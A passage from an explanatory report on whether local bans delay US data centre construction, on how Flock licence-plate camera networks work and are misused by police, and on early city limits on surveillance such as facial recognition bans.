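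State tax exemptions reduce the overall gain. Virginia gave up nearly $1 billion in sales tax in a year, or more than $50,000 for each permanent data centre job. That overstates the cost, because without the exemption some data centres would have gone to other states and Virginia would have collected nothing from them. Texas reportedly spent $1 billion on data centre subsidies in the 2025 fiscal year. The Ohio Chamber of Commerce, which represents businesses, calculates that data centres brought Ohio a net fiscal benefit of $2.7 billion in 2024.

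Residents often cannot check whether a subsidy deal was worthwhile. According to Scott, the campaign group Good Jobs First found that 36 states had subsidies specifically for data centres but only 11 disclosed which companies received them.

### Which harms can a county prevent?

A county with full zoning powers can deal with noise much more easily than with electricity prices. These are the usual limits, though they vary by state:

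| Complaint | What a county can usually do | What others control |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity bills | Refuse the site, but not set rates | State utility commissions divide costs among customers; federal regulators oversee most wholesale markets |
| Water | Require low-water cooling as a condition of approval | The water utility decides on supply; states often license wells and river use |
| Air | Keep turbines and generators away from homes | State or local air agencies set emission limits |
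| Noise | Set limits, require distance from homes, demand a sound study before approval | Usually little |
| Weak local benefit | Negotiate local taxes and payments | The state decides on sales-tax exemptions |

A county could set a separate limit for low-pitched noise. It could also cap daily water use in the permit and require the operator to publish its meter readings.

Regulators have more effective tools than counties for limiting electricity bills. Beer and colleagues count at least 38 special electricity tariffs for very large customers introduced since 2018, 30 of them in 2025 and 2026. No county can order data centres to buy their capacity in a separate auction, but Monitoring Analytics wants PJM to go further than the tariffs and require this, so that data centre demand would no longer raise the price for everyone else.

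A county that bans a data centre may keep out its noise and protect the local water supply. But if the developer builds elsewhere in PJM, the county's residents will still pay the higher capacity charges, and another county will collect the property tax.

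## Do data centre bans and pauses stop building?

Local moratoriums have so far delayed few data centres that were close to opening. Broader opposition, including lawsuits and rezoning disputes, has stopped or delayed many more proposals, but many of these were at an early stage and some reappeared nearby. Pauses by state governments are a bigger threat to construction, mainly to data centres due in 2028 or later.

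### Two estimates that seem to conflict

In October 2026 the research firm SemiAnalysis examined about 21 GW of data centres planned in areas with local moratoriums and found that only three projects, totalling about 2.3 GW, were likely to open late, according to Tom's Hardware's *300-plus local data center bans have only delayed just three US projects*. The firm expected 38 GW to come online in 2027. Its estimate left out the Texas pause on environmental permits. In September it had estimated that 1.5 GW out of roughly 20 GW was likely to open late, according to *The Datacenter Backlash Goes Bipartisan* (Barkin, Ma and Knuhtsen, 2026).

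By contrast, Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* counted at least 75 projects, worth about $130 billion, that local opposition had blocked or delayed between January and March. The count fell to 45 projects worth $68 billion in the next quarter, according to TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026).

SemiAnalysis forecasts when each data centre will open by comparing filings from local governments and utilities with satellite images of construction. It gives little weight to an announcement until the developer has at least two of land, a source of power and permits (Knuhtsen, Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros, 2026, *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled*). A moratorium changes the forecast only if it pushes back an opening date that the firm considered realistic.

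Data Center Watch finds disputed projects by searching local news, government filings, petitions and social media. Its first report, *$64 billion of data center projects have been blocked or delayed* (2025), counted a project as blocked if authorities refused a permit or the developer withdrew because of local opposition. It counted a project as delayed if the original timetable had slipped but the developer was still seeking approval. The count therefore included projects held up by lawsuits and long reviews, whether or not the area had a moratorium. The report warned against attributing delays to opposition alone, since access to power and market conditions also affect them.

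Under these definitions, a project can stay on the list after winning approval. Powhatan County, Virginia, approved a $3 billion data centre in October 2024, but Data Center Watch still listed it as delayed the following March because it needed a substation and power lines that opponents might fight.

The two estimates are also in different units, one in dollars and the other in gigawatts. Two projects in the 2025 report, of 50 MW and 300 MW, would each have cost $10 million per MW. At that price, $130 billion would pay for about 13 GW, more than five times the 2.3 GW that SemiAnalysis expects to open late. This conversion is very rough, partly because some announced costs include the computers and others may not.

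Both estimates can be right. A developer can announce a $10 billion campus without a customer, equipment or a grid connection. If residents defeat it, Data Center Watch adds $10 billion to its total, while SemiAnalysis has little or nothing to remove from its forecast for 2027. Knuhtsen and colleagues argue that opposition often stops speculative rezonings but rarely slows funded projects already under way.

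Counts vary widely with the definition used. The consultancy Carbon Direct found 46 AI data centre projects that community opposition had blocked or stalled between January 2024 and mid-May 2026, fewer than Data Center Watch found in three months.

Many data centres also open late for other reasons. More than a quarter of the 110 projects due in 2025 were delayed, according to Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026). Hiar's *Data center construction delays grow* (2026) reports that the research firm Sightline Climate expected delays to 30 to 50 per cent of the 140 projects due in 2026, for reasons including opposition and shortages of power and grid equipment. Knuhtsen and colleagues consider that forecast far too high, because they think Sightline mostly tracks large, publicly announced projects, which are the most likely to be delayed. Either way, a late opening in a county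 with a moratorium is weak evidence that the moratorium caused the delay.

Both organisations make money from this research. SemiAnalysis sells its forecasts to technology companies, energy firms and investors, and has publicly committed itself to predicting rapid growth. Data Center Watch sells detailed reports on political risk, which are worth more to customers if the risk is large. The AI security company 10a Labs funds Data Center Watch, according to Exponent (2025). Outsiders cannot fully check the 2026 figures because neither organisation has published all its project data.

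### How a project escapes a moratorium

Some moratoriums cover places where almost nobody was planning to build. At least four Indiana counties had adopted one by April 2026, and SemiAnalysis had found nothing beyond early-stage proposals there. In Maine, where the legislature tried to pause data centres statewide, it found less than 5 MW planned. That figure probably leaves out the mill-site project that led the governor to veto the bill, which suggests that the firm's audit can miss projects that matter a great deal locally.

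In other places, developers have found sites the moratorium does not cover, such as land inside a city when only the county has imposed one. Other developers may already have their approvals. Barkin and colleagues found that most of the capacity in restricted areas either was already legally protected or did not need the affected approval until after the pause expired.

A moratorium's effect depends on when it falls in a project's schedule. A data centre can take more than four years from land purchase to opening, and in several metropolitan areas the wait for a grid connection alone is seven to ten years. If a developer buys land in 2027, expects electricity in 2032 and needs a building permit by 2030, a one-year moratorium in 2027 would not delay it, because it would be waiting for the utility anyway. The same moratorium could delay a developer by a full year if it has its land, equipment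 and power ready and lacks only the permit.

A well-funded project can also face long delays without a moratorium. Oracle's Project Jupiter, in Doña Ana County, New Mexico, planned to generate its own electricity from gas. In March 2026 the state's environment department postponed its decision on the turbines by three months and ordered a public hearing, citing about 7,155 comments and the applicant's plans to change its application. Oracle switched to fuel cells, which pollute less but still need gas. The pipeline then stalled after the state refused to let it cross public land and federal officials ordered a full review. Knuhtsen and colleagues moved their forecast for the site's first power from 2027 to 2029. Local opposition and the decision to depend on an unbuilt pipeline both contributed to the delay.

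### What can change even if building continues

A moratorium that delays few projects can still affect what developers propose. According to Knuhtsen and colleagues, developers increasingly withdraw proposals before a formal vote because opponents in other counties could cite a public refusal. In July 2024, for example, a developer dropped a $400 million proposal in Fauquier County, Virginia, before its planning commission hearing. No moratorium was in place, but the prospect of losing a vote may have had the same effect.

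Opposition can also get residents a better project. In nearby Henrico County, DC Blox proposed a data centre of up to 195,000 square feet, then withdrew it in November 2024 after residents and county staff raised concerns about noise and appearance. Three months later it proposed a single-storey building a third of the size, farther from homes, but on a part of the property that needed no rezoning, which left the county with less control over the project.

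Larger companies have begun to change their practices too. Barkin and colleagues report that Amazon's cloud business and Google have started to drop the non-disclosure agreements that kept local officials from discussing projects. They also expect that developers will have to pay for the infrastructure their data centres need. It is hard to tell how much of this is due to moratoriums, because state laws and election campaigns have pushed companies in the same direction.

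The risk of a moratorium can raise costs even in places that never adopt one. After New York's pause, the lobbyist Joseph Hoefer said developers had to assume that the same could happen anywhere (Long and Webb 2026, *'I wouldn't call it panic'*). A hypothetical developer that has borrowed $1 billion at 8 per cent interest would pay $80 million for each year of delay. Lenders who fear delays may ask for a higher rate or wait to lend until the project has all its permits. Sightline predicted in February that the spread of moratorium proposals would lead to more cancellations, but its database then held only nine cancelled projects.

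The hardest effect to measure is on sites that developers never propose. Data Center Watch's *Briefing 09/24/2026* (2026) describes several governments that acted before receiving a proposal. Santa Fe County, New Mexico, adopted an 18-month moratorium in June. Independence County, Arkansas, chose one that lasts through 2031, much longer than most, because its water supply is limited. Developers looking for land may skip these counties. Neither Data Center Watch nor SemiAnalysis can count projects that nobody announced, so both could underestimate the long-term effect of moratoriums.

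### Does a county pause send developers to small towns?

In July 2026 the supervisors of Linn County, Iowa, voted 2–1 to stop approving data centres on unincorporated land for 18 months. Sami Scheetz, who voted against, worried that developers would turn to smaller municipalities with weaker rules, according to Direct Message News' *Linn County, Iowa just froze all new data center approvals* (2026). A small town may have no planner or lawyer who has worked on such projects, and would have to negotiate with some of the world's richest companies.

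Palo, a town of fewer than 1,500 people, is the obvious place to test whether the county's pause pushes developers into towns, because the pause does not apply within its limits. Palo is the closest town to the shut Duane Arnold nuclear plant, and Google was exploring a data centre near the plant. But the plant would probably have attracted developers anyway, so Google's interest does not show that the pause pushed it towards Palo. Palo had finalised its own data centre ordinance that summer, though it may lack the staff to enforce it.

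The best evidence of displacement comes from Arizona. In May 2024 the developer Tract withdrew a $14 billion project in Goodyear and Buckeye after residents pressed officials to refuse the rezoning. In August it announced a similar project elsewhere in the Buckeye area, near the airport, with the mayor's support. The withdrawn project made up more than three-quarters of the $18 billion that Data Center Watch listed as blocked in its 2025 report. It stayed in that total because Data Center Watch treats a new proposal nearby as a separate project. The total can therefore rise even when construction in a region does not fall.

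Tract's move supports only part of Scheetz's argument. Tract did go elsewhere, but it left because residents opposed a rezoning, not because of a moratorium, and it chose a place where it had political support. Nothing suggests that Buckeye was a weaker negotiator.

Knuhtsen and colleagues report that developers commonly move projects to friendlier jurisdictions and look for unincorporated land, where they often need fewer approvals. A city's moratorium could therefore push projects into the county, and a county's moratorium could push them into a town. The second would have happened in Mercer County, Kentucky, if Burgin had annexed a site there.

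Local officials seem to take displacement seriously. Superior, Wisconsin, adopted a one-year moratorium in June 2026 after Google proposed a $2 billion data centre in neighbouring Hermantown, Minnesota. Harpersville, Alabama, adopted one after developers had approached nearby communities. If enough neighbouring towns do the same, developers have to look much farther away for a site.

These cases show that displacement happens, but not how often, or whether it usually harms small towns. To find out, researchers could compare applications in towns next to a place with a new moratorium with applications in similar towns elsewhere. In 2025 Data Center Watch listed a related comparison for future research, between regions where opposition had changed policy and regions where it had failed.

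### Is the country getting less AI computing capacity?

None of the project trackers has shown that local bans and pauses have reduced national AI computing capacity. About three-quarters of the 33.8 GW that Barkin and colleagues expect in the 20 leading states in 2027 is already under construction. *Datacenters 2027* (Eliahou Ontiveros, Knuhtsen and Patel, 2026) forecasts that the world will add more than 50 GW that year. Forty campuses totalling over 24 GW are already at an advanced stage. The investor Brad Gerstner expected only about 25 GW when SemiAnalysis was forecasting 43 GW, but he called his number a hunch.

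In August 2026 the property company CBRE reported record construction and a vacancy rate of 1.4 per cent in the main American markets (Vincent, 2026), which also suggests continued growth. Local approvals now also limit where companies build, alongside power and fibre-optic connections. With so little spare space, customers would notice a widespread delay, but high demand alone could explain the low vacancy rate.

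The outlook for 2028 is less certain. Barkin and colleagues expect the United States to add 62.2 GW that year, and developers have not started building most of it. Texas accounts for nearly 30 per cent of the total, or about 18 GW, so they consider a long permit freeze there the biggest risk to their forecast. Gina Hinojosa, who won the governor's race in November, has promised to keep a moratorium until the legislature passes new protections for residents. If permits resume only when new laws take effect in late summer 2027, the freeze will have lasted nearly a year.

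Thomas (2026), in *Newly Elected Governors Could Pause 41% of America's Planned Data Centers*, counts nine states where a governor or governor-elect has imposed or promised a pause. These states contain 158.6 GW of planned capacity, or 41 per cent of the roughly 387 GW planned nationwide. Developers will probably leave much of that national total unbuilt, which is more than six times what SemiAnalysis expects the country to add in 2028. Thomas notes that the 56.7 GW under construction nationwide is less exposed, because the governors' promises mostly concern new projects.

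Delaying buildings might not reduce computing by the same amount either. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues think that a shortage of memory and processor chips could become the main constraint in 2027 or 2028. In that case, companies could install the available chips in whichever data centres were ready, so some building delays would do little to reduce the country's computing.

### The case for and against a pause

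The main argument for a moratorium is still that councils need time to write rules, which is the reason most of them give. A moratorium also gives a council bargaining power, because the developer wants the pause to end.

Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont has the broader aim of slowing the industry down while the country works out what AI will do to jobs, privacy and children's mental health, and whether it threatens human existence. Local moratoriums have done little to slow the industry, because they affect only a small part of the national total of data centres. The moratoriums could help indirectly if they lead more states to act.

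Brookings argues that moratoriums may quieten residents for a while but will not slow the industry nationally. It considers a pause useful only if officials spend it collecting data and negotiating with companies and residents. Companies keep much of the relevant information private, which makes collecting data harder and explains why estimates of the effects vary so much. A county could require future applicants to disclose their water and power use, but it would have to write that rule before the pause ended.

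Another objection is that officials could deal with many complaints without stopping applications. The Georgetown Climate Center calls moratoriums a "blunt policy instrument" and suggests that more transparency, consultation and conservation could address some concerns in advance. This works best where the government already has the power to impose conditions, because developers otherwise have less reason to agree to them.

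Brookings is more critical of permanent bans, which it says could threaten the digital economy if lawmakers draft them too broadly. A county might reply that it is only refusing a site, as it might refuse a quarry, and that companies can build elsewhere. This argument is reasonable for one county but less convincing as more places refuse, because the data centres that everyone uses have to be built somewhere.

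Industry supporters also warn about competition with China. Representative Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, said a blanket moratorium would "hand AI over to China". The SemiAnalysis figures make this a weak objection to local pauses, since delaying 2.3 GW is unlikely to decide an international race. The objection is stronger against a national pause or a long one in Texas. Caleb Max, who heads an AI industry association, put some of the responsibility on the companies, saying the backlash would get much worse unless they started to solve the problem.

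Barkin and colleagues are much less worried about strict conditions than about pauses, because a developer can pay for a grid upgrade or change its cooling system and keep building. A county that wants safer projects may therefore achieve more, with less disruption, by setting conditions than by pausing, provided it already has workable rules. Linn County already had a data centre ordinance when it adopted its pause, and its staff have until early 2028 to improve that ordinance. They are expected to study water, electricity, noise and distances from homes.

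## How do licence-plate camera networks work, and what do they do for and against the public?

Plate-reader networks record most of the vehicles that pass their cameras, and police, often in another state, can search the records later. The best recent study suggests that fixed cameras cut car theft by about a tenth, but the evidence on other crimes is weak. Police have stopped innocent drivers because of the networks, and officers have used them to stalk women. Nobody knows how common misuse is, because many police departments rarely check their officers' searches.

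### One car's path through the system

A Flock licence-plate camera is about the size of a shoebox and hangs on a pole. It uses a solar panel and a mobile connection, so Flock can put it almost anywhere. Licence-plate readers typically take an infrared picture and a colour picture of each passing car and record the time and place, according to the National Institute of Justice, a federal research agency.

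Software then has to read the plate. *Video-based Vehicle Surveillance in the Wild* (2025) explains that this is difficult because a distant plate may fill only a few pixels, and dirt or another car may hide part of it. Flock's system gives each reading a confidence score. Other software identifies the car's make, colour and details such as bumper stickers or a bike rack. Flock calls this description a "vehicle fingerprint". Officers who have no plate number can use it to search for, say, every white minivan with bumper stickers.

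The system then checks the plate number and issuing state against the hot lists. If both match and the confidence score is high enough, it alerts the police. An officer is supposed to check the plate by eye before stopping the car.

The Illinois driver is not on any list, so no alert goes out, but the system still keeps the record. Flock's standard retention period was 30 days until August 2026, when the company cut it to seven. If the town shares its data with a police department in Texas, an officer there can search her plate number before the record expires to see where and when cameras photographed her car. Flock logs the search but does not require a warrant, and the driver will probably never hear about it.

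Licence-plate camera records can reveal a lot about someone's routine. In Norfolk, Virginia, 176 Flock cameras logged a retired veteran named Lee Schmidt 526 times between mid-February and early July, or about four times a day, according to a lawsuit described in Schneier's *Flok License Plate Surveillance*. *Surveillance Inequality* (Keener, Finn and Baird, 2026) mapped 614 plate readers in the surrounding Hampton Roads region after a judge unsealed their locations, and found them concentrated in mostly Black and high-poverty neighbourhoods. Residents of those neighbourhoods are therefore likely to appear in the records more often.

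### How local cameras become a national record

Flock installed its first camera in Atlanta in 2017. It now has more than 120,000 cameras in over 6,000 communities, and they scan plates 20 billion times a month, according to a *Washington Post* investigation republished by The Philadelphia Inquirer as *How rogue officers turned a nationwide camera network into a tool* (2026). The system has about 140,000 active users. Early contracts cost around $3,000 per camera per year, which small towns could afford.

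For that price, a small town can also get access to other agencies' camera records. Each customer owns its data and chooses which other agencies may search it, and many share widely because they want the same access in return. Plymouth, a Minneapolis suburb with 16 permanent Flock cameras, used to share its data with about 36 other departments. *Flock Safety says it will totally be better* (Rankin and Lauer, 2026) reports that thousands of agencies in 49 states can search and share data through Flock. In Washington state, one user at a county sheriff's office ran two searches across 89 networks, according to Axios' *Washington police data gaps let the feds in, report finds* (2025).

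This did not require any government to decide to build a national tracking system. The network would hold about 20 billion records at any time if every customer kept them for 30 days, and about 4.7 billion if every customer kept them for seven.

Sharing data also makes a city's own rules harder to enforce. A city can forbid its officers to help with immigration arrests, but officers elsewhere who can search its data may have no such rule. An agency with access can also search on behalf of one without it. *San Francisco Police Cuts Off Proxied License Plate Queries* (Zhou, 2026) reports that a routine audit in San Francisco in May 2026 found that a regional intelligence centre had made 299 searches for federal or out-of-state agencies over roughly a year. The centre is in California, so its searches would have looked like those of any other local partner.

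### Why an accurate camera can still produce many false alerts

Very few of the cars on the road are wanted, so even a small error rate can produce a large share of false alerts. Flock's totals work out at about 5,500 reads per camera per day, or 500,000 for a city with 90 cameras. Assume that the software misreads 1 per cent of plates, and that one misread in 1,000 happens to match a plate on the hot list. (That would be true if the list contained 200,000 of a state's 200 million possible plates.) The table shows what happens in two such cities:

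| Per day | 1 in 10,000 cars is wanted | 1 in 100,000 cars is wanted |
|---|---|---|
| Wanted cars that pass a camera | 50 | 5 |
| Correct alerts | About 50 | About 5 |
| Misread plates | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| False alerts | 5 | 5 |
| Share of alerts that are false | 9 per cent | 50 per cent |

The cameras are equally accurate in both cities, but the second has fewer wanted cars to find.

The share of false alerts also depends on how often the cameras misread plates. Flock claims its cameras correctly capture 93 of every 100 plates, according to the Institute for Justice's *Dozens of Innocent Motorists Have Been Pulled Over, Detained at Gunpoint* (2026). If the other seven were all misreads, 43 per cent of alerts would be false in the first city and 88 per cent in the second. The true shares should be lower, because a plate the software cannot read triggers no alert, and Flock filters out low-confidence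 readings.

Published error rates differ enormously. According to the Institute for Justice, Flock sent police in Roseville, California, 1,427 alerts over two years about cars listed as stolen or used in a felony, and the cameras had misread the plate in 71 per cent of them. Flock's chief executive puts the error rate at fewer than nine per million alerts (Langley, 2026, in *Flock Updates Privacy, Accountability, Security, and Transparency Safeguards*). That figure covers only reported errors, and officers who spot a misread on the screen may ignore it without reporting it. The Roseville figures date from 2023 or earlier, and the software may have improved since.

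A correct reading can also mislead police if the hot list is wrong. The Los Angeles Police Commission Office of the Inspector General's *Review of the Department's ALPR System and Use in the Field* (2026) examined alerts from readers in police cars during August and September 2025. In 161 cases, officers confirmed that the plate matched the list but then found the vehicle had not been stolen. In the same two months, 337 alerts led to the recovery of a stolen vehicle and 68 led to a total of 74 arrests. The police department did not fully record what officers did after alerts, so these counts may be incomplete.

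### When a false alert becomes a police stop

On 28 June 2026, four police cars boxed in Joel Feder and his wife in a shop car park in Plymouth, Minnesota. Feder reviews cars for *The Drive* and was testing a Range Rover on loan from the manufacturer. Officers with their hands on their guns ordered the couple out. Police had been following the car through Flock alerts for days, according to Feder's article *How Flock Cameras Wrongly Tracked Me for Days Over ‘Stolen’ Plates* (2026).

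The manufacturer had lost a different plate, 34 03 DTM, at a photo shoot in Los Angeles. The police report recorded it as 34 DTM, without the two small digits in the middle. Feder's plate was 34 10 DTM, but Flock's software also missed the small digits and found a match. An officer who compared the full plate in the photograph with the hot list entry could have seen that they differed. The public learned of the mistake because Feder was a journalist. An officer told him that Flock was also flagging four other cars with similar plates in Minnesota that week.

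The Institute for Justice counted at least 27 cases since 2018 in which errors involving fixed plate readers led police to stop, detain or arrest innocent people. Its list has since grown to 37 entries. In nearly two-thirds of the original 27, officers pointed guns at people before discovering the mistake. Machine errors caused about a third of the cases. In the rest, officers entered the wrong information or misunderstood the system's output.

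Hugo Parra's case in San Diego was a human error of this kind. Police looking for a red Alfa Romeo after an attempted carjacking in November 2025 found a similar car in Flock's records and arrested Parra, who had been a passenger in it. The record they misused was also good evidence of his innocence, because the camera had photographed the car five miles from the crime at about the time it happened. Parra still spent nearly a month in jail. Ars Technica's *Man jailed for a month despite Flock showing he was 5 miles* (2026) describes his lawsuit, which made the case widely known.

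Courts and news reports reveal only some wrongful stops. The Institute for Justice found only one place, Oak Park, Illinois, that regularly published figures. In a typical reporting period, at least a third of the stops prompted by Flock alerts there ended with police releasing the driver because of data problems.

### Do plate readers reduce crime?

The early trials tested plate readers mounted on patrol cars. In Virginia, Cynthia Lum and colleagues at George Mason University randomly assigned patrols with readers to 15 of 30 crime hot spots and found no detectable effect on car theft. In Mesa, Arizona, a police squad used readers on some randomly chosen routes and checked plates by hand on others. The readers led to more arrests and recovered cars, but car theft did not fall on those routes. It fell on the hand-checked routes in the following weeks, according to the Reason Foundation's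 *Automated license plate readers require scrutiny—and due process*.

*Do License Plate Readers Enhance the Initial and Residual Deterrent Effects of Police Patrol?* (Koper, Lum and colleagues, 2022) later compared 785 patrols with and without readers at 33 hot spots. According to the Center for Evidence-Based Crime Policy's *LPR Deployment in the Field*, patrols with readers do not appear to prevent more crime than ordinary patrols.

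Fixed cameras might work better because they watch a road all day. *The Impacts of Large-Scale License Plate Reader Deployment on Criminal Investigations* (Koper and Lum, 2019) found that police in Charlotte, North Carolina, solved more car thefts and robberies after installing nearly 100 fixed readers, especially where the readers were concentrated. But the improvement was no longer statistically significant once the study accounted for other differences between cases.

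Atlantic City, New Jersey, put fixed licence-plate readers on every road into and out of the city. *An Evaluation of a Major Expansion in Automated License Plate* (Shjarback and Sarkos, 2025) found that shootings, car thefts and property crime fell afterwards, but violent crime as a whole did not. The city started another crime-reduction programme in the same month, so the study cannot separate their effects.

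The strongest evidence for fixed cameras comes from two criminologists and former police officers, Scott Mourtgos and Ian Adams, who describe their 2026 working paper in City Journal. They compared 216 police agencies, which began using one supplier's cameras at different times, with about 1,800 agencies of similar size. In the year after the cameras went live, car theft fell by about 11 per cent relative to the comparison group. Other property crime did not fall by a similar amount, which makes a general drop in crime a less likely explanation.

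The results on solving crimes are less clear. Arrests for car theft rose by about 16 per cent, but the rise began before the cameras were officially switched on. Police departments often buy cameras as part of a wider campaign against car theft, which may explain some of the arrests and part of the fall in theft. The cameras did not raise the share of stolen cars that police recovered, though recovered cars came back about six hours sooner. Police find many stolen cars without a camera, because thieves abandon or crash them.

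Flock, the supplier, provided the installation records but did not fund the research, according to Flock Safety's *Independent Study* (2026). The company adds that the fall in theft was concentrated in places that had the most car theft beforehand. Cameras may help most where theft is worst, but if cities bought them when theft was unusually high, it would probably have fallen somewhat anyway.

### What Flock's own figures measure

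Flock's marketing makes much larger claims than the independent research supports. Flock Safety's *How Many Crimes Do Automated License Plate Readers (ALPRs) Solve, Anyway?* put the number of crimes solved with licence-plate readers at 700,000 a year, or 10 per cent of all reported crime in the United States. Flock employees did the research, and two academics oversaw it. One of them, Johnny Nhan of Texas Christian University, later said he "would have done things much differently", according to 404 Media's *Researcher Who Oversaw Flock Surveillance Study Now Has Concerns About It*.

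Flock Safety's *How Effective Is Flock* (2026), a newer survey of nearly 700 customer agencies, estimates that the system assisted in 20 per cent of solved cases in places that use it. It also counts more than a million investigations and incidents that the cameras "supported" in 2025. By August, Langley wrote of more than one million crimes "solved" each year with Flock's assistance. These are different claims, because an investigation can use a plate record and still fail, or succeed without needing it.

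A count of "assisted" cases can be misleading, as stolen-car recoveries show. More than 40 per cent of customers told Flock that it had been involved in recovering at least half of the stolen vehicles in their area, yet Mourtgos and Adams found no increase in the recovery rate. Both findings can be true if police would have found most of those cars anyway.

Licence-plate cameras can also matter a great deal in individual cases that studies of car theft do not measure, such as finding a missing child a few hours earlier. Police used Flock in the search for the suspect in a fatal shooting at Brown University, and the company says its system detected over 1,000 missing people in July 2026.

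### Searches for immigration and abortion cases

In October 2025, *Leaving the Door Wide Open*, from the University of Washington Center for Human Rights, reported that US Border Patrol had searched plate records in Washington state, where the law limits police help with immigration enforcement. At least eight local agencies had shared their networks directly with Border Patrol, which had also searched at least ten other networks whose owners had not explicitly given it access. The researchers used public records requests to get Flock's audit logs, which show who searched and when. Police in Auburn and Lakewood, two of the eight agencies, said they had not known about the searches until the researchers told them, Government Technology reported.

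Flock had already admitted running limited pilot programmes with two federal agencies, Customs and Border Protection and Homeland Security Investigations. In Langley (2025), *Ensuring Local Compliance*, the company said the pilots were meant to combat crimes such as human trafficking and that some of its earlier public statements had been inaccurate.

Federal agents can also get data through local police. Minnesota law limits plate data to criminal investigations, but a *Star Tribune* investigation found that federal agencies had used partnerships with local police for civil immigration enforcement (Kelley, 2026, *Plymouth is latest Minnesota city to ditch Flock cameras*). Plymouth's police said they had never shared their camera data with federal agencies.

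In the best-known search from another state, a sheriff's officer in Johnson County, Texas, searched more than 83,000 Flock cameras for a woman in May 2025, including cameras in states where abortion is legal. The officer gave the reason as "had an abortion, search for female". The news site 404 Media found the entry in audit logs. The sheriff said his office was worried about the woman's safety. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, later obtained records showing that deputies had opened a "death investigation" and asked prosecutors whether they could charge her. She was not charged.

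Some searches raise privacy concerns even when the officer has a legitimate reason to look for someone. In April 2025, deputies in Brown County, Wisconsin, used Flock to find a man with an outstanding warrant. They also saw that he had repeatedly travelled to Michigan, where marijuana is legal. They cited those trips, and said they smelled marijuana, to justify searching his car.

### Officers who tracked partners and victims

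The *Washington Post* found at least 50 officers whom authorities had accused of misusing plate readers, 46 of them through Flock. In 26 cases, investigators said the officers had tracked wives, girlfriends, exes, exes' new partners or women they wanted to meet. The *Post* confirmed more than a dozen further cases the following week, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Flock unveils changes after Post report on police misuse of its network* (2026).

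Michael Steffman, a police chief in Georgia, looked up the plates of his former girlfriend Marci Bakely and her daughter about 600 times. Bakely searched her home for hidden cameras before Steffman told her that he had used Flock. He claimed to have done it only once. She learned the real number from Have I Been Flocked, a website that lets people search published audit logs. State agents arrested Steffman in November 2025, and he died before trial.

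The same website exposed a Milwaukee officer accused of tracking his partner and one of the partner's exes nearly 180 times, according to the Institute for Justice's *Police Have Reportedly Used License Plate Readers to Stalk Romantic Interests*. In Milwaukee, a detective who investigated a colleague's misuse of the cameras then faced charges for his own searches, which he had labelled "test" or "training". In Menasha, Wisconsin, an officer allegedly used Flock to check whether his girlfriend had visited an abortion clinic. That case surfaced when she complained to another police department.

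The San Diego case is different because the police department approved the searches. Its internal affairs unit used plate readers to track an officer and a domestic violence victim he was allegedly having an inappropriate relationship with. The department said it had used the cameras in six internal investigations, each into a specific allegation, and that its rules allowed such use, according to NBC 7 San Diego's *San Diego City Council votes to end Flock contract* (2026). Raul Campillo, a council member who had supported the cameras, called the tracking inappropriate surveillance of a member of the public. It became public shortly before the council voted to end the programme in November 2026.

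### How common is misuse?

The 46 known Flock cases amount to about one for every 3,000 active users. David Ulevitch, a partner at the Flock investor Andreessen Horowitz, called the number "infinitesimally small" and credited Flock's logs with catching the officers, but officers can be caught this way only if someone checks the logs.

Many departments don't seem to audit their users' searches. In 2020 California's state auditor examined four agencies and found that none had ever audited any user's searches. Los Angeles police policy requires periodic audits of plate data, but by July 2026 the department's audit division had published only one report, in 2022. Search records may also contain too little detail for a useful audit. In Joplin, Missouri, a campaign group found that 85 per cent of searches had a one-word reason, such as "suspicious", and fewer than 3 per cent were linked to a criminal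 case.

In 2013 Minnesota's legislative auditor reviewed searches of a different police database and found signs of misuse by more than half of its 11,000 law enforcement users. Plate readers may be misused far less often, and some audits have found no misuse. An audit in Pasadena, California, tied the searches it reviewed to legitimate police purposes, according to Pasadena Now's *Audit Finds No Misuse of Pasadena Police Flock License Plate Reader System* (2026). Random checks by outside auditors across many agencies would give a much better estimate of misuse than counting officers who were caught.

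### What Flock has changed, and what critics still want

Flock long argued that controlling officers was their departments' job. In August 2026, about a week after the *Washington Post* investigation, it announced stricter rules. Langley (2026) sets out the main ones:

- **Retention:** The default falls from 30 days to seven, but existing customers keep their current period. Officers can save particular records for longer as evidence.
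- **Case codes:** By the end of 2026, officers must enter one for every search. They can skip it in an emergency, but a supervisor must then review the search.
- **Automatic checks:** All police customers must adopt Audit Assistance, which looks for unusual patterns such as repeated searches for one plate. Flock will also suspend users whose searches look abnormal until an administrator reviews them.
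- **Sharing:** A city can let outside agencies search its data for violent crimes, for example, but not for immigration enforcement.

Savannah, Georgia, fired six police employees in August after the automatic checks in Audit Assistance alerted the department to misuse. Only about a third of agencies had turned the tool on by then, so making it compulsory could reveal many more cases.

But each control has a weakness. An officer can enter a false reason for a search, and the ACLU's *Despite New Updates, Flock's Creepy Cameras Remain Major Civil Liberties Threat* argues that users have easily evaded such requirements before. False reasons could also get around the new limits on sharing. In some towns, the administrator who reviews suspicious searches is the police chief, so this review would have done little to help Bakely.

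EFF's *Too Little, Too Late* (2026) objects that Flock could reverse the changes if police customers began leaving for a competitor. EFF wants legislators to set the limits instead. Langley told the *Post* that he had also hoped lawmakers would make the optional safeguards compulsory, and that Flock acted because they had not.

The Institute for Justice wants police to get a warrant before searching the records, because under Flock's rules officers still decide whom to look up. Christian Quinn, a former police commander in Virginia who now advises police departments and technology companies, replies that police usually need plate information quickly and that waiting for a judge could delay their response to a danger. To address that objection, the institute's model law exempts emergencies, stolen cars and records less than 24 hours old. Police could still get immediate alerts about stolen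 cars, but they would generally need a judge's approval to search the past month of a driver's records.

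## What have cities, counties and states done to limit surveillance technology, and do the limits hold?

More than 200 local governments have stopped using Flock's licence-plate readers, and at least 28 states have laws on plate readers, many of which limit how long police keep the records or whom they share them with. No state has banned the readers outright, and no county is known to have. A government can reliably switch off its own cameras, but it has much more trouble controlling records that other agencies can search, or stopping its officers from asking a neighbouring agency for help.

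### What happened to the facial recognition bans

Before the dispute over plate readers, cities had tried to restrict facial recognition software, which compares a face in an image with a database of known faces. San Francisco became the first major American city to ban its use by city departments, including the police, when its supervisors voted 8–1 in May 2019. Oakland and Somerville, Massachusetts, followed within months, and Boston in 2020. Portland, Oregon, went further that year by also barring private businesses from using it in places open to the public. King County, Washington, which includes Seattle, adopted the first county ban in 2021. Vermont and Maine restricted police use statewide.

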